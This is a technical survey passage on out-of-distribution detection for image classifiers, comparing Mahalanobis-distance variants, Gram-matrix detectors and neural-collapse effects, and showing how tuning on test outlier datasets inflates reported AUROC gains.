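The plain Mahalanobis score has often done worse than MSP on near-OOD inputs. It also fails on networks whose feature vectors vary a lot in length, and it misses anomalies that show up only in layers it doesn't use. Researchers have proposed a repair for each problem, but most help mainly with certain networks and inputs.

### Directions that all classes share

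With 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal image averages 512 under the Gaussian model, or 1 for each principal direction, and its standard deviation is 32. Suppose an unfamiliar image contributes 2 instead of 1 in each of ten directions. Its total rises by 10, less than a third of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. In a sum over those ten directions alone, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, so the same rise would be more than two standard deviations and much easier to detect.

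Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images were farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions contributed a large part of the total distance.

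Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images without regard to class:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = \min_c D_c(f) - D_0(f), \qquad D_0(f) = (f-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(f-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training features, and a high score flags the input as OOD. In a direction where every class has the same mean, the class Gaussians match the overall Gaussian, so the two distances cancel. The score therefore depends on the directions that separate the classes. The method has no settings to tune and needs no OOD data.

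The earlier example with two features shows the effect. The class means were $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$, and the features had variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. The overall Gaussian has its mean at $(3,0)$. The variance of the second feature is still 0.25, but that of the first rises to 13 because the distance between the classes now counts as variation.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative distance |
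|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| $(-4,0)$ | 4 | 3.77 | 0.23 |
| $(3,2)$ | 18.25 | 16 | 2.25 |
| $(0,2)$ | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |

The relative distance still ranks $(3,2)$, which lies between the classes, as the most suspicious point. But it gives $(0,2)$ the same value as the class mean, even though $(0,2)$ is four standard deviations from the mean along the second feature. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that directions like this one, which are nearly useless for classification, were the ones that separated SVHN from CIFAR-10. The subtraction therefore discards information that can help detect far-OOD inputs.

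On near-OOD tests it usually helped, but not always:

| Network | Normal data | OOD data | AUROC, plain → relative | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% → 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% → 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Trained from scratch | DNA sequences | DNA from unseen classes | 53.1% → 69.0% | 66.5% |
| ViT, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.2% → 79.9% | not applicable |
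| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 93.1% | 92.3% |

On both CIFAR tests with networks trained from scratch, the plain score was worse than MSP, and the relative score was less than one point better than MSP. Fine-tuning a pre-trained vision transformer (ViT) on the normal data improved detection far more than changing the score did. After fine-tuning, the relative score had a slightly lower AUROC than the plain score. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions.

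In the DNA experiment, the plain score also got worse as the classifier improved. Its AUROC fell from 66 percent early in training to 53 percent at the end, while accuracy on test sequences rose from 82 to 86 percent. The relative score improved with accuracy and then levelled off. An operator who uses the plain score and picks the most accurate version of a network could therefore get a worse detector without noticing.

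Another option is to change the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* reports that its adjustment raised the plain score's average AUROC on near-OOD tests from 68.8 to 79.8 percent with a ResNet-18 and also improved the relative score.

### Feature length

At ImageNet scale, the plain score's results vary widely between networks. Müller and Hein compared a SwinV2 transformer with an older ViT on NINCO, a near-OOD test set cleaned of ImageNet objects. The SwinV2 had higher classification accuracy, at 87.1 percent against 84.5, but at a 5 percent false-alarm rate its Mahalanobis score missed 58.2 percent of the NINCO images, compared with 31.3 percent for the ViT.

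They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, its feature vectors should have nearly the same length, because the squared length stays close to $\text{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32 and typically varies by only 2 percent. In the SwinV2, lengths varied much more than expected under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes. In the ViT, they were roughly as expected.

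Because of these variations, the detector scored images with long feature vectors as unusual and images with short ones as normal, whether or not they were OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. As a feature vector shrinks towards zero, its squared distance to class $c$ approaches $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, and the image passes if that value is below the threshold for even one class. Plain black or single-colour images often cause weak activations throughout the network, which explains why some Mahalanobis detectors miss even these.

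Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat f = \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert_2}$$

The engineer computes the class means and the covariance from these rescaled vectors, and the detector rescales the features of each new image in the same way. Nothing needs tuning or retraining. In the SwinV2, the mismatch between the classes' variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also spread more evenly across the 1,000 classes. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the flagged normal images came from 634 classes before the change and 728 after it.

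Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets: NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures. Averaged over all of them, the miss rate at 5 percent false alarms fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. Some of the individual models:

| Model | Missed at 5% false alarms, plain → unit length |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% → 44.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% → 26.7% |
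| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8% → 18.8% |
| EVA02-L14 | 19.7% → 17.7% |
| ViT-L16, "augreg" training | 21.0% → 23.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 49.5% → 52.0% |

Of 16 detectors, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average miss rate on 30 of the 44 models. On NINCO it cut the SwinV2's miss rate to 31.3 percent, level with the older ViT. Detection got worse on three models. Two of them, including the older ViT, were trained with a recipe called "augreg", and their feature lengths did not need correcting.

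Scaling features to unit length also helped the relative distance, but less, reducing misses from 41.8 to 38.9 percent. Without this scaling, the relative and plain distances performed almost equally on average across these models, so subtracting the overall Gaussian helped little here. For one ConvNeXtV2, the subtraction reduced misses on NINCO from 30.3 to 28.1 percent but raised them on Textures from 30.4 to 33.2 percent, a trade-off expected from the two-feature example.

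Rescaling the features to unit length also fixed the failures on trivial images. On 17 sets of synthetic images such as noise, the plain score missed at least 10 percent of the images in 5 of the sets for a ConvNeXtV2, in 10 sets for the SwinV2 and in 14 sets for a ViT trained on images with captions. After rescaling, the score missed less than 10 percent of the images in every set for all three networks. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, rescaling lowered the average miss rate over eight networks from 52.5 to 44.1 percent.

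*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) introduces a setting $\beta$ that continuously adjusts how much the features are rescaled, from 0, which leaves them unchanged, to 1, which gives them all unit length. It chooses $\beta$ from two properties of the normal data: how many directions the features vary in locally, and how quickly the variance within classes drops from one principal direction to the next. The chosen value often did better than either 0 or 1. The same properties also strongly predicted how well the Mahalanobis score worked on a given network, so an engineer may be able to spot an unsuitable network before seeing any OOD data.

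### Neural collapse and the distances to other classes

Late in training, many classifiers approach a state called neural collapse. The penultimate-layer features of each class gather tightly around the class mean, the class means become equally far from one another, and the final layer's weights line up with those means. Distance should work well as a score in such a network, because normal images lie very close to one of a few well-separated points and an image whose features land anywhere else is far from all of them by comparison. If the classes are spread out instead, they occupy much of the space where unfamiliar images might fall.

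Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use this geometry to get more out of the Mahalanobis distance, which normally considers only the nearest class. In the networks they examined, a normal image was close to one class and about equally far from all the others, so its distances had a high variance. For OOD images the nearest class stood out less, and the variance was lower. Their score adds this variance to the usual one, computed from unit-length features:

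$$S(x) = -\min_c D_c(\hat f) + \alpha\,\text{Var}_c\big[D_c(\hat f)\big]$$

The detector flags images with low scores, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. Suppose two images have squared distances to four classes of (2, 10, 10, 10) and (2, 6, 8, 8). Mahalanobis++ gives both the same score, because the smallest squared distance is 2 in each case. The variances are 12 and 6, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the scores that include the variance are −0.8 and −1.4, and the second image is more likely to be flagged.

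In a fully collapsed network, a normal image is at distance zero from its own class and at the same squared distance $K^2$ from each of the other $C-1$ classes, so the variance of these squared distances is $K^4(C-1)/C^2$. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance for normal images stays close to this value when the collapse is nearly complete, and that it exceeds the variance for any OOD image whose features point far enough away from every class mean.

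Real networks are evidently some way from these conditions, since the variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.9 percent on ImageNet. Added to the distance, it brought a modest improvement. The table gives averages over all the OOD datasets for each kind of normal data, with three networks for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other two:

| Normal data | Plain Mahalanobis (AUROC / FPR95) | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
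|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2% / 62.9% | 87.8% / 47.4% | 88.6% / 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% / 90.7% | 82.8% / 70.3% | 83.8% / 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% / 66.5% | 90.8% / 49.6% | 91.1% / 45.6% |

Rescaling the features accounts for most of the improvement over the plain score. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary energy score, with an FPR95 of 39.8 percent, still missed fewer OOD images than MahaVar.

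The size of the gain fits the theory. For 1,000 class means to be equally far apart, a network needs at least 999 features, and the ViT-B in the test has only 768. Its AUROC rose by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the ResNet-50 and the Swin transformer. The weight $\alpha$ was tuned on validation sets that include OOD images, but a ratio-based version without $\alpha$ did slightly better on the ResNet-50, so the gain there does not depend on tuning.

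Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the link between collapse and detection more broadly. For each trained network, they measured collapse in eight ways and ranked 22 detection scores. The more two networks differed in collapse, the more their rankings tended to differ, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores that compare features with class prototypes or decision boundaries did well in strongly collapsed networks. In fine-tuned ViTs, which were only weakly collapsed, the scores that did best measure how badly a simple low-dimensional model of normal features reconstructs an image.

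The plain Mahalanobis score was not usually among the best in either group. Mahalanobis++ beat it in 93 percent of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61 percent on ViTs, but rarely reached the top set on these small datasets. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34 percent of cases, more than any other score, while the plain version was best in 6 percent. Removing the directions with the least variance before computing the distance improved the plain score in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. This supports Ren and colleagues' diagnosis that these directions mostly add noise.

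If collapse determines which detector works, measuring it should help an engineer choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple predictor on VGG-13, a convolutional design, and used it to pick a shortlist of about eight scores for each ResNet-18. The performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55 to 80 percent smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. This comparison is biased toward the shortlist, because finding its best score requires OOD data, but the shortlist also beat random ones of the same length. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well.

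A network can collapse its training images tightly around their class means while new normal images stay scattered. The detector would then estimate too small a covariance and place ordinary images too far from the class means. This may partly explain the DNA experiment, where training accuracy reached 99.96 percent, test accuracy was 86 percent and detection got worse. The same risk is a good reason to set the threshold on held-out images and never on the training set.

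### The choice of layer

The repairs so far all use the penultimate features, so they don't help if the anomaly leaves no trace there. Anthony and Kamnitsas had shown with pasted squares and rings that the best layer depends on the anomaly, and they found the same with real chest X-rays. They labelled half of the frontal scans in a large collection by hand, then trained networks on scans without medical devices to recognize pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In one test the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In another they trained the networks only on men's scans and used women's scans as OOD data.

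| Score on a ResNet-18 | AUROC, pacemakers | AUROC, unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers added | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis, all but the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The score was barely better than chance at the last hidden layer, where most later work applies it. Whether a patient has a pacemaker doesn't matter much for recognizing fluid, so the network may have discarded the evidence by that layer. Leaving that layer out of the sum raised the AUROC by 6 to 7 points. The best layer was different for each anomaly, and finding it required the OOD scans, so the bottom row is an upper limit that an operator couldn't expect to reach.

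They also flagged a scan whenever any one of their four detectors at different depths did. The average accuracy over normal and OOD scans was then 71.4 percent for the two anomalies together, compared with 68.1 percent for the best weighted sum of layers. They again used OOD scans to choose the thresholds. Combining detectors this way makes a strict false-alarm limit harder to meet, because four detectors that each flag 1 percent of normal images could together flag up to 4 percent.

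The classifier's labels apply to women as well as men, so under the usual benchmark rule the women's scans are normal inputs from a changed population. A hospital might still reasonably want an alarm, because nobody has checked the classifier on women.

### Correlations between channels

Average pooling, the first step of the layer-wise Gaussian detector, discards where in the image each pattern occurs. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, keep some of this information by recording which patterns occur together. For a layer with $n$ channels, they arrange the activations in a matrix $F$ with one row per channel and one column per position, and compute the Gram matrix

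$$G = F F^\top$$

The entry for two channels multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products, so it is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. If both channels have activations (1, 1, 0, 0) over four positions, their entry is 2. If the second channel has (0, 0, 1, 1) instead, the entry is 0. Average pooling gives 0.5 for each channel in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

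The detector also uses higher-order versions, which raise every activation to a power $p$ first and take the $p$-th root of the result:

$$G^{(p)} = \big(F^{p}\,F^{p\,\top}\big)^{1/p}$$

Both powers apply to each entry separately. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations, and Sastry and Oore use every order from 1 to 10.

Setting up the detector takes only normal images. For every class, the engineer records the smallest and largest value of each entry over all the training images that the network assigns to that class. When a new image arrives, the detector looks up the ranges for its predicted class and measures how far each entry $v$ falls outside its range:

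$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

If the range is 2 to 10, a value of 12 gives a deviation of 0.2 and a value of 1 gives 0.5. The detector adds up the deviations within each layer, divides each layer's total by its average on held-out normal images so that no layer dominates, and adds the results. It therefore treats an image as suspicious if the activity inside the network doesn't fit the label that the network gives the image.

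Across 24 combinations of network, normal data and OOD data, this detector had the highest detection rate at 5 percent false alarms in 15 and was on a par with the best in 6. Its rivals included Mahalanobis and ODIN detectors tuned on samples of the OOD data, while the Gram detector used none. Some of the results:

| Network and normal data | OOD data | Detected at 5% false alarms, tuned Mahalanobis → Gram |
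|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6% → 95.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 87.8% → 97.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% → 80.8% |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% → 85.8% |

The gain in the second row is open to question, because Lee and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 96.4 percent for their full detector on the same kind of network and data. The Gram detector is only about one percentage point better than that.

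Early layers and high orders contributed the most. Gram matrices are a standard way to describe an image's style and texture, so the detector probably responds mainly to differences in appearance. That would also explain its main weakness. Sastry and Oore say it does not perform well on near-OOD tests such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where both datasets contain small photographs of similar things.

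### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that none of the scores discussed so far measures whether an input came from the training distribution. Confidence measures how sure a classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. The paper argues that no adjustment to the scores can fix this, because a classifier trained only on the known classes has no reason to learn what distinguishes other inputs from them.

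In one small experiment, a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 percent accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Separating cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7 percent. Neural collapse doesn't prevent this overlap, because the features of dogs can fall in the middle of the cat class even when that class is perfectly compact.

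Confidence can also be low on normal images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network splits its confidence between them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unfamiliar classes, the confidence scores had an AUROC of only about 60 percent.

Researchers tried to determine how much of the Gaussian score's error comes from information missing from the features and how much from information the Mahalanobis distance fails to use. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images and treated its AUROC as the best that any detector using these features could achieve. Even this classifier made clear errors on ImageNet-OOD. They then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the principal components that worked best for each OOD dataset, which raised the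 AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse, so an operator can't choose components without knowing which OOD images to expect. Similarly, the high-variance directions of a CIFAR-100 network revealed CIFAR-10 images as OOD, while the low-variance directions of a CIFAR-10 network revealed SVHN images.

A better model of the normal data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose normal inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector that knows the normal distribution perfectly flags numbers far from zero on either side, and its AUROC is 85.5 percent. One that flags only large positive numbers reaches 92.1 percent, because it avoids false alarms on very negative numbers, where there are few OOD inputs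 to catch. The best score is the ratio of the two densities, as Paplhám and colleagues also found, and the normal data determine only one of them.

Li and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the Gaussians fitted in-distribution images less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. This complicates the usual explanation that Mahalanobis++ works because unit-length features are closer to Gaussian. Removing the misleading effect of feature length may matter more than improving the fit.

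Yet these scores often work well, even on near-OOD inputs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-100 and reached an AUROC of 95.5 percent against CIFAR-10 with the Mahalanobis score and 91.9 percent with MSP. A combined ViT and ResNet reached 96.2 percent. The researchers scored about 96 percent when they tried a somewhat easier form of the task by eye.

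Pre-training probably explains this result. The network had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with thousands more classes than ImageNet, so it could very likely distinguish cars, dogs and ships before it learned the CIFAR-100 classes. A ViT pre-trained without labels reached 88.8 percent, while one pre-trained with labels reached 93.1 percent when Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning at about the same accuracy. Architecture also seems to matter, since a pre-trained ResNet with slightly higher accuracy than the ViT reached only 90.1 percent. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training helps, and they found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks whose pre-training data included ImageNet-21k, the source of those test images.

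The objection is therefore correct about guarantees but overstated as a description of practice. A linear classifier's performance is not a true upper limit, because the Mahalanobis distance is quadratic in the features and can separate groups that no linear boundary can. Li and colleagues' comparison of the best existing scores also left out Mahalanobis++, a simple change to the Mahalanobis score that needs no OOD data and cut the average miss rate on ImageNet by more than seven percentage points. Even so, the miss rates Li and colleagues measured are high. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP missed an average of 66.5 percent of OOD images at 5 percent false alarms. The largest network, a ViT-G pre-trained on internet-scale data, still missed 56 percent of ImageNet-OOD.

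## How tuning on outliers inflates reported gains

Researchers have often tuned ODIN and the layer-wise Mahalanobis detector on images from the same OOD dataset they later test on. Even though the test images are new, the detector can succeed by recognizing features of that dataset. This helps little in actual use, where unfamiliar inputs come from other sources.

### The same detectors tuned on two kinds of data

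The 2018 paper that introduced the layer-wise detector contains a natural experiment on this point. Lee and colleagues tuned both their detector and ODIN twice, first with images from the OOD dataset used in the test and then with altered copies of normal images in their place. To make the copies, they used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value by a small amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. MSP has no settings, so its results are the same in both cases. Some of the detection rates at 5 percent false alarms:

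| Network and normal data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN, real outliers → altered images | Mahalanobis, real outliers → altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% → 12.2% | 91.9% → 41.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% → 31.6% | 90.9% → 56.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% → 40.3% | 96.4% → 75.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7% | 70.6% → 39.8% | 82.5% → 62.2% |
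| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 16.7% | 41.2% → 42.1% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN | LSUN | 74.3% | 77.3% → 76.3% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

In the first row, the Mahalanobis detector lost 50 percentage points, and ODIN scored below plain MSP. ODIN is identical to MSP at a temperature of 1 with no perturbation, so the tuning must have picked settings that suited the altered images but hurt detection on SVHN.

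The Mahalanobis detector's detection rate changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 18 combinations of network, normal data and OOD data. The large losses occurred when SVHN was the OOD data or when the network was the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. For that ResNet, the average detection rate over three OOD datasets fell from 91 to 56 percent.

Lee and colleagues say that their detector, tuned on altered images, outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers. By detection rate, this is true in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD data. They include the first row, where their detector's rate is 41.9 percent and ODIN's is 62.7 percent.

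The losses probably occur because the best layer weights depend on the kind of OOD input, as found both by Anthony and Kamnitsas and by Krumpl and colleagues.

The experiment does not isolate the benefit of knowing the test source, because the altered images may be poor stand-ins for OOD images of any kind. Real outliers from another source might have worked better. Kamoi and Kobayashi found some evidence for this when they combined the Mahalanobis score with ODIN. The combination detected unseen kinds of OOD data well after they tuned it on realistic outliers. When they tuned it on altered images, adding ODIN made detection worse in some cases.

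### Testing on a third dataset

A cleaner test is to tune on one outlier dataset and test on another. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, call this procedure OD-test. It uses a normal dataset, an outlier dataset for choosing the detector's settings and threshold, and a different outlier dataset for the final test. They used image datasets ranging from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, along with two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 triplets of datasets for each method, compared with 46 pairs under the usual scheme. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of normal and OOD images, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

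The crudest method, an ordinary neural network trained to separate normal images from outliers, was the most revealing. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68 percent when the OOD images came from a third dataset. If it still accepted almost all normal images, it must have missed about 64 percent of the OOD ones.

The usual scheme generally exaggerated results most for methods with more freedom to adapt to the outliers. ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80 percent.

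Part of this loss may come from the threshold, which in OD-test depends on the outlier dataset. A detector can rank new OOD images well and still score poorly because its threshold is in the wrong place. An operator who sets the threshold on normal data avoids that problem. We need a measure without a threshold, such as the AUROC, to find out whether the ranking itself gets worse.

### Measuring the inflation

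Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, made this comparison. They split the normal validation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Each detector is fitted twice:

- In the within protocol, it is fitted on $A$ and $t_a$.
- In the hold-out protocol, it is fitted on $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets.

The test images are $B$ and $t_b$ in both protocols. Let $w(t)$ and $h(t)$ be the resulting AUROCs. The inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of OOD datasets:

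$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

The two AUROCs should be about equal if a detector learns what unfamiliar images have in common, but $w(t)$ will be higher if it learns features specific to one dataset.

Lee and Kang used five OOD datasets with 11 public ImageNet networks, and six OOD datasets with six network designs that they trained on CIFAR-100. The fits ranged from a single constant to neural networks with hundreds of thousands of weights.

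### A reference with nothing to tune

To see how much a fit adds, Lee and Kang also needed a good score that involves no fitting to OOD data. They built one from the two quantities that MahaVar uses, the smallest squared distance and the variance of the squared distances. Their score, VarRatio, is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big]$$

A high value flags the image. MahaVar instead weights the variance by a constant $\alpha$, and the right value of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the distances. Suppose one image has squared distances of (2, 10, 10, 10) to four classes and another has (1, 5, 5, 5). Their variances are 12 and 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the nearest distance minus the weighted variance is 0.8 for the first image and 0.7 for the second, which makes the first slightly more suspicious.

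Doubling all the lengths multiplies the squared distances by 4 and the variances by 16. The results become −11.2 and −0.8, so the second image is more suspicious. Rescaling shifts every VarRatio score by the same amount, so the ratio of distance to variance is larger for the second image at either scale.

Two public ResNet-50 networks with the same design but different training recipes had typical ratios of variance to nearest distance of 24 and 1,651. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.076 for one and 0.0073 for the other, so a value published for one network may be badly wrong for another.

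VarRatio had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. It reduced the average miss rate at 5 percent false alarms from 46.2 to 41.8 percent on ImageNet, and from 73.3 to 72.8 percent on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100's near-OOD data, plain MSP had a higher AUROC than VarRatio, at 78.1 percent compared with 76.5.

Giving the variance equal weight in the ratio is a choice. Lee and Kang searched for a better exponent and a second constant directly on the test sets, but this raised the average AUROC on ImageNet by only about half a point.

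### What survives on a new dataset

The table compares VarRatio with four fits. Two of them combine 13 summary scores, such as the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits. The other two use all the penultimate features directly. Each cell gives the result of the within protocol, then that of the hold-out protocol, and "missed" means the miss rate at 5 percent false alarms:

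| Fit | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet missed | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 41.70% | 80.84% | 72.72% |
| 13 scores, linear | 92.09% → 90.15% | 32.95% → 38.80% | 85.23% → 80.42% | 63.87% → 74.63% |
| 13 scores, neural network | 93.37% → 89.84% | 29.27% → 39.06% | 87.62% → 79.77% | 55.97% → 75.51% |
| All features, linear | 98.91% → 91.65% | 4.98% → 35.32% | 94.51% → 74.70% | 26.20% → 79.84% |
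| All features, neural network | 99.08% → 91.41% | 4.17% → 32.45% | 94.21% → 74.54% | 26.59% → 77.83% |

For ImageNet, the linear fit on all the features missed only one OOD image in 20 under the within protocol, but more than one in three on a dataset that played no part in the fit. The drop in AUROC, from 98.91 to 91.65, greatly understates this failure.

Even on a new dataset, the linear fit for ImageNet beat VarRatio by 2.5 points of AUROC and missed 35 percent of the OOD images, compared with 42 percent for VarRatio. But the AUROC gain under the within protocol was 9.8 points, so about three quarters of it disappeared on the new dataset.

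On CIFAR-100, the fit performed worse than VarRatio on new datasets. Its AUROC was six points lower, and it missed 80 percent of the OOD images instead of 73. Anyone who relied on the within protocol would have replaced VarRatio with a worse detector. The paper's title therefore describes the CIFAR-100 results better than the ImageNet ones, where the fits did learn something about novelty.

The inflation was positive for every OOD dataset in all the cases that the paper breaks down, so it was not due to one unusual dataset. For the linear fit on ImageNet features, it was 15.1 points on SSB-hard, the OOD dataset closest to ImageNet, but 2.8 points on OpenImage-O.

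Ordinary overfitting from too many parameters doesn't explain the result, which depended much more on the choice of inputs. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as inputs and increased the fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.1 to 93.4 percent within a dataset and fell only from 90.2 to 89.8 percent on new datasets.

### Hiding the names of the classes

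An OOD dataset often resembles some known classes more than others. Suppose most of its images land near the class for spider webs. A detector fitted to that dataset using the distance to each named class can learn to flag images near spider webs, which works well on that dataset but fails on the next. If the detector is given the distances without the class names, such as 2 for one class and 9 for the rest, it can't learn this shortcut.

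Lee and Kang tested this by giving the same linear method the same distances in two forms, one in a fixed order of classes and the other sorted from smallest to largest. Both also included the squared length of the feature vector after adjusting for the covariance, so each contained 1,001 numbers for ImageNet and 101 for CIFAR-100.

| Distances | ImageNet AUROC, within → new dataset | CIFAR-100 AUROC, within → new dataset |
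|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05% → 88.94% | 86.85% → 80.02% |
| In class order | 98.44% → 90.11% | 92.95% → 76.12% |

Sorting reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and it did so on all 17 networks. This is strong evidence that class identity causes much of the inflation, because the number of inputs, the fitting method and the distances themselves were all the same.

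Sorting the distances does not always give a better detector. On new ImageNet datasets, the fit with distances in class order still had the higher average AUROC. The better form on ImageNet also depended on how strongly the fitting method penalized large weights. On CIFAR-100, the sorted form was better on average under every variant.

A second control compared the 13 summary scores with 13 random combinations of the features. The summary scores do not depend on which class is which, but a combination of features can respond to a particular class. The inflation on ImageNet was 1.9 points for the summary scores and 10.9 points for the random combinations.

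The random combinations were also poor detectors, with an AUROC of only 69 percent even within a dataset, so their large inflation might have come from poor detection in general. To check, Lee and Kang compared two fits on CIFAR-100 that did equally well on new datasets. Inflation was 4.1 points for the fit using sorted distances and 16.8 points for the one using distances in class order.

### Length and angle

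For a linear detector, a short derivation shows where the inflation comes from. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of OOD dataset $t$ and those of normal images, and let $\Sigma$ be a covariance matrix that both groups share. A linear score with weights $w$ separates the two groups by

$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

which is the gap between their average scores, in standard deviations. If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

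The best weights for dataset $t$ are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$, and they give a separation equal to the length of $\Delta_t$, measured in a way that accounts for the covariance. In the hold-out protocol, the weights come from the average difference $\bar\Delta$ of the other datasets instead. Only the part of $\Delta_t$ that points along $\bar\Delta$ then contributes, so the separation shrinks to $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two. The loss is

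$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

With a length of 2, the AUROC within the dataset is 92.1 percent. On a new dataset it drops to 89.8 percent if the cosine is 0.9, and to 71.4 percent if the cosine is 0.4. Lee and Kang measured similar cosines on ImageNet, with averages of 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it.

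Over 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation. The formula assumes a linear score and a shared covariance, so it applies to the neural-network fits only by analogy. An engineer can compute it without running the hold-out test, but needs several OOD datasets to do so, and can't use them to find the angle to a kind of input that none of them contains.

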